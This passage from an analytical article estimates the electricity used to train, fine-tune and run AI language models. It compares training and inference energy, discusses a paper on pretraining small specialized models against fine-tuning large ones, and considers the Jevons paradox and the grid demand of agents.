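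The table uses the same energy per answer for every model. A model as small as Olmo should need less than a large one, and so break even later. Bahi lists measurements of open models ranging from about 0.03 to 1.9 watt-hours per response, depending mainly on size.

Hugging Face cites an estimate of 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day. At that rate, short answers would take about 480 days to use as much electricity as Grok 4's final training run, and 13 years to reach the figure in the last row. Reasoning answers would match the final run in 35 days. Developers usually replace a model within about a year, so a chatbot giving only short answers might never use as much electricity as its development did.

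These times are shorter when calculated from the mean energy per query instead of the median, because a few very long queries account for much of the energy and raise the mean. According to Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference*, Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours each, which is more than twice their median. If a tenth of the queries are long reasoning ones, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

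### The research behind the final run

The last row of the table assumes that OpenAI's proportions apply to xAI. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at different scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. These are shares of spending, so they probably overstate the electricity used in research.

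An openly documented project shows similar proportions. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss family of models trained from the developers' earlier base models instead of from random weights. The continued pretraining used about 1.1 gigawatt-hours, compared with roughly 5 for the original pretraining. But the logged production runs account for only about 2 million of the project's 9 million allocated GPU-hours, and the developers estimate that the whole allocation comes to 5 gigawatt-hours. Reusing the base models saved most of the energy of a final run, yet the project as a whole still used about as much as the original pretraining.

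OpenAI split its computing capacity evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, which includes a share of development, fits that division. If inference uses 0.34 watt-hours of that, development accounts for a little under half.

The short-answer figure accounts for very little of the electricity in the serving half, though. At 0.34 watt-hours each, 2.5 billion prompts a day would use about 310 gigawatt-hours a year. Half of OpenAI's capacity, running all year at 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, would use about 9,000 gigawatt-hours. The real total is lower, because newer chips do the same work on less power and the company added hardware during the year, but it is not thirty times lower. Reasoning, agents, video and idle machines probably make up most of the difference. Hausfather found the small numbers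 for chatbots hard to reconcile with total consumption for the same reason.

### Many specialized models on one base

Fine-tuning changes the sum because many models can share one pretraining run. If the models built on a base give N answers between them, and model k gives n_k of those, then

energy per answer of model k = (P + R)/N + F_k/n_k + I_k

The first term shrinks with everybody's use and the second only with the model's own.

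The table covers a hypothetical case in which 10,000 companies each want a specialized version of Olmo 3 32B and expect a million answers from it. It leaves out research and uses 5 kilowatt-hours for a single pass over 30 million tokens.

| How each company gets its model | Share of the base (Wh) | Own training (Wh) | Inference (Wh) | Total per answer (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes on 30 million tokens | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
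| Repeats Ai2's full post-training | 0.12 | 191 | 0.34 | 191 |
| Pretrains its own base | none | 1,246 | 0.34 | 1,246 |

Light fine-tuning on a shared base model uses about 1/2,700 as much energy per answer as 10,000 separate pretraining runs. A company that repeated Ai2's whole reinforcement learning programme would lose most of that advantage. After about 15,000 answers, inference has used more energy than a 5-kilowatt-hour fine-tuning run. A help desk with 500 questions a day would reach that point in a month.

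*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review, warns that the number of fine-tuned variants may create a nontrivial burden. With runs this small, about 240,000 would equal the electricity used for Olmo's base model. But people rarely fine-tune only once. Trying 20 combinations of settings and data before choosing one uses 100 kilowatt-hours, and at that rate 12,000 finished models would match the base model.

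### When pretraining a small model beats fine-tuning a large one

The main argument of *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026) is that when a company fine-tunes a large model, the model's size adds to the cost of every answer. The paper comes from DatologyAI, which prepares training data.

They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens and specialized them in music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs, using about 300 million tokens for each subject. Some models were trained on the specialized text only during fine-tuning. For others, the researchers also mixed it into pretraining from the start, at up to 5% of the tokens. At 5%, a model went through the specialized text about 33 times in pretraining before being fine-tuned on it.

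Mixing the subject data into pretraining lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry, compared with using it only in fine-tuning. A model pretrained with the music data needed 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens to equal the best model that was trained on that data only in fine-tuning. Baek and colleagues also pretrained a larger model, with 3 billion parameters, on general text and then fine-tuned it. The small model pretrained with subject data beat the larger one on proofs, and closed 81% of the gap between the two sizes on music but only 23% on chemistry.

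Early mixing helps because it delays overfitting. In fine-tuning, every batch contains only special text, and after about five passes the loss on new text begins to rise. In pretraining, the general text in each batch keeps the model from memorising. Baek and colleagues describe the loss on new special text after T pretraining tokens as the sum of a falling and a rising part:

test loss = A × T^(−b) + C + G × T^g

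The first two terms are the training loss, and the last is the gap between training and test loss, which widens with repetition. When music made up 10% of the data, the last term dominated after about 70 billion tokens. When the specialized dataset had only 3 or 30 million tokens, the advantage shrank or reversed in long pretraining runs. Many companies' private datasets would be about that size.

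Once a service has processed about a trillion tokens, they say, pretraining and serving the small model costs less in total than fine-tuning and serving the large one. They don't show their calculation, but counting operations gives a rough check. Pretraining the small model takes 1.2 × 10^21 operations, and five passes of fine-tuning on the large one take about a fiftieth of that. The small model then saves 4 × 10^9 operations on every token it reads or writes, so it makes up the difference after about 290 billion tokens. That figure drops to about 5 billion if writing a token takes twenty times as much GPU time as training on one, as it did for Olmo. A company that gives 10,000 answers a day of 500 tokens each would reach 5 billion tokens in under three years, 290 billion in 160 years and a trillion in about 550. For most companies, the case for pretraining therefore depends on how well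 they use their processors when serving the model.

The large model in this comparison is also weaker than the one a company would choose. Baek and colleagues pretrained it on 200 billion tokens, while anyone can download open models of similar size that were trained on trillions. The energy used to train those models is already spent, and it is divided among thousands of users. The paper's argument is strong for large services in subjects far from ordinary web text, but weak for a firm with a few million tokens of its own documents.

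### Cheaper adaptation and total use

Using less energy per answer does not necessarily reduce total energy use. Hausfather reports that the best AI chips now do about 150 times as much arithmetic per joule as in 2016, and that Google cut the energy used by its median Gemini prompt 33-fold in one year. Total consumption still rose. He calls this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

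The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between November 2021 and late 2024, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that each tenfold fall in cost expands demand more than tenfold. If use grows as the fall in cost raised to the power e, total energy rises whenever e is greater than 1. But models also became far more capable in those years, and Ostrovsky attributes the growth in demand mainly to this, along with the larger models it requires. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026. Nobody has separated the effect of price from the effect of quality, so e remains unknown.

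With fine-tuning, most of the extra energy would go to running the adapted models. A model that gives a million short answers uses 340 kilowatt-hours on inference and, in the earlier example, 5 on fine-tuning. If fine-tuning used no electricity, the total would fall by about 1.4%. One additional model built only because fine-tuning is so cheap would cancel the savings on 68 others.

Fine-tuning can also reduce energy use if a small fine-tuned model takes over work from a large one. Hausfather infers from prices that small models use a fifth to a seventh as much energy per token. A company that moved its short answers to a small model would save about 0.28 watt-hours per answer and recover the energy used for fine-tuning after about 18,000 answers.

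Agents are a bigger worry for electricity grids than chatbots. Bahi points out that 24 watt-hours a day for each of a billion people is a steady demand of one gigawatt. If a billion people each asked a chatbot ten short questions a day, they would need about 0.14 gigawatts. If they all used agents as heavily as Hausfather, they would need 125 gigawatts, slightly more than the average electricity use of all American industry in 2025.

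### What a gain in data efficiency would save

If Olmo could be pretrained on a thousandth of the text, with the same computation per token, its pretraining would use about 1.2 megawatt-hours instead of 1,172. That is less energy than a child's brain uses by the age of seven.

For a widely used model, the saving would be modest. If Olmo gave 100 billion short answers, inference would take 34,000 megawatt-hours and development about 2,100, so the new method would save about 3%. The saving would also be small for a large company, since final runs take only about 5% of OpenAI's computing, based on the shares given above. Most experiments are training runs too, so the saving could approach half if they used less energy in the same proportion and researchers ran the same number of them as before.

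Learning more from each token usually takes more computation per token, so even these figures are optimistic. If a method needs d times less data but c times more computation per token, it saves energy by a factor of d/c. Reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem is the extreme case, since it cut the number of problems from 1,209 to one but needed more attempts. EntiGraph's synthetic text is a milder case, since writing it probably took more electricity than training on it. The brain seems to achieve a higher d/c, with d at about 20,000 and c, measured in energy per token, at about 60.

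A method with the brain's ratio would cut Olmo's pretraining to 3.5 megawatt-hours, about the electricity an American household uses in four months. The power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, Ostrovsky reports, while the energy needed to reach any given level of ability has fallen quickly. These trends suggest that most developers with a 340-fold saving would use much of it to train a larger model, or hundreds of specialized models that no longer had to share a base.
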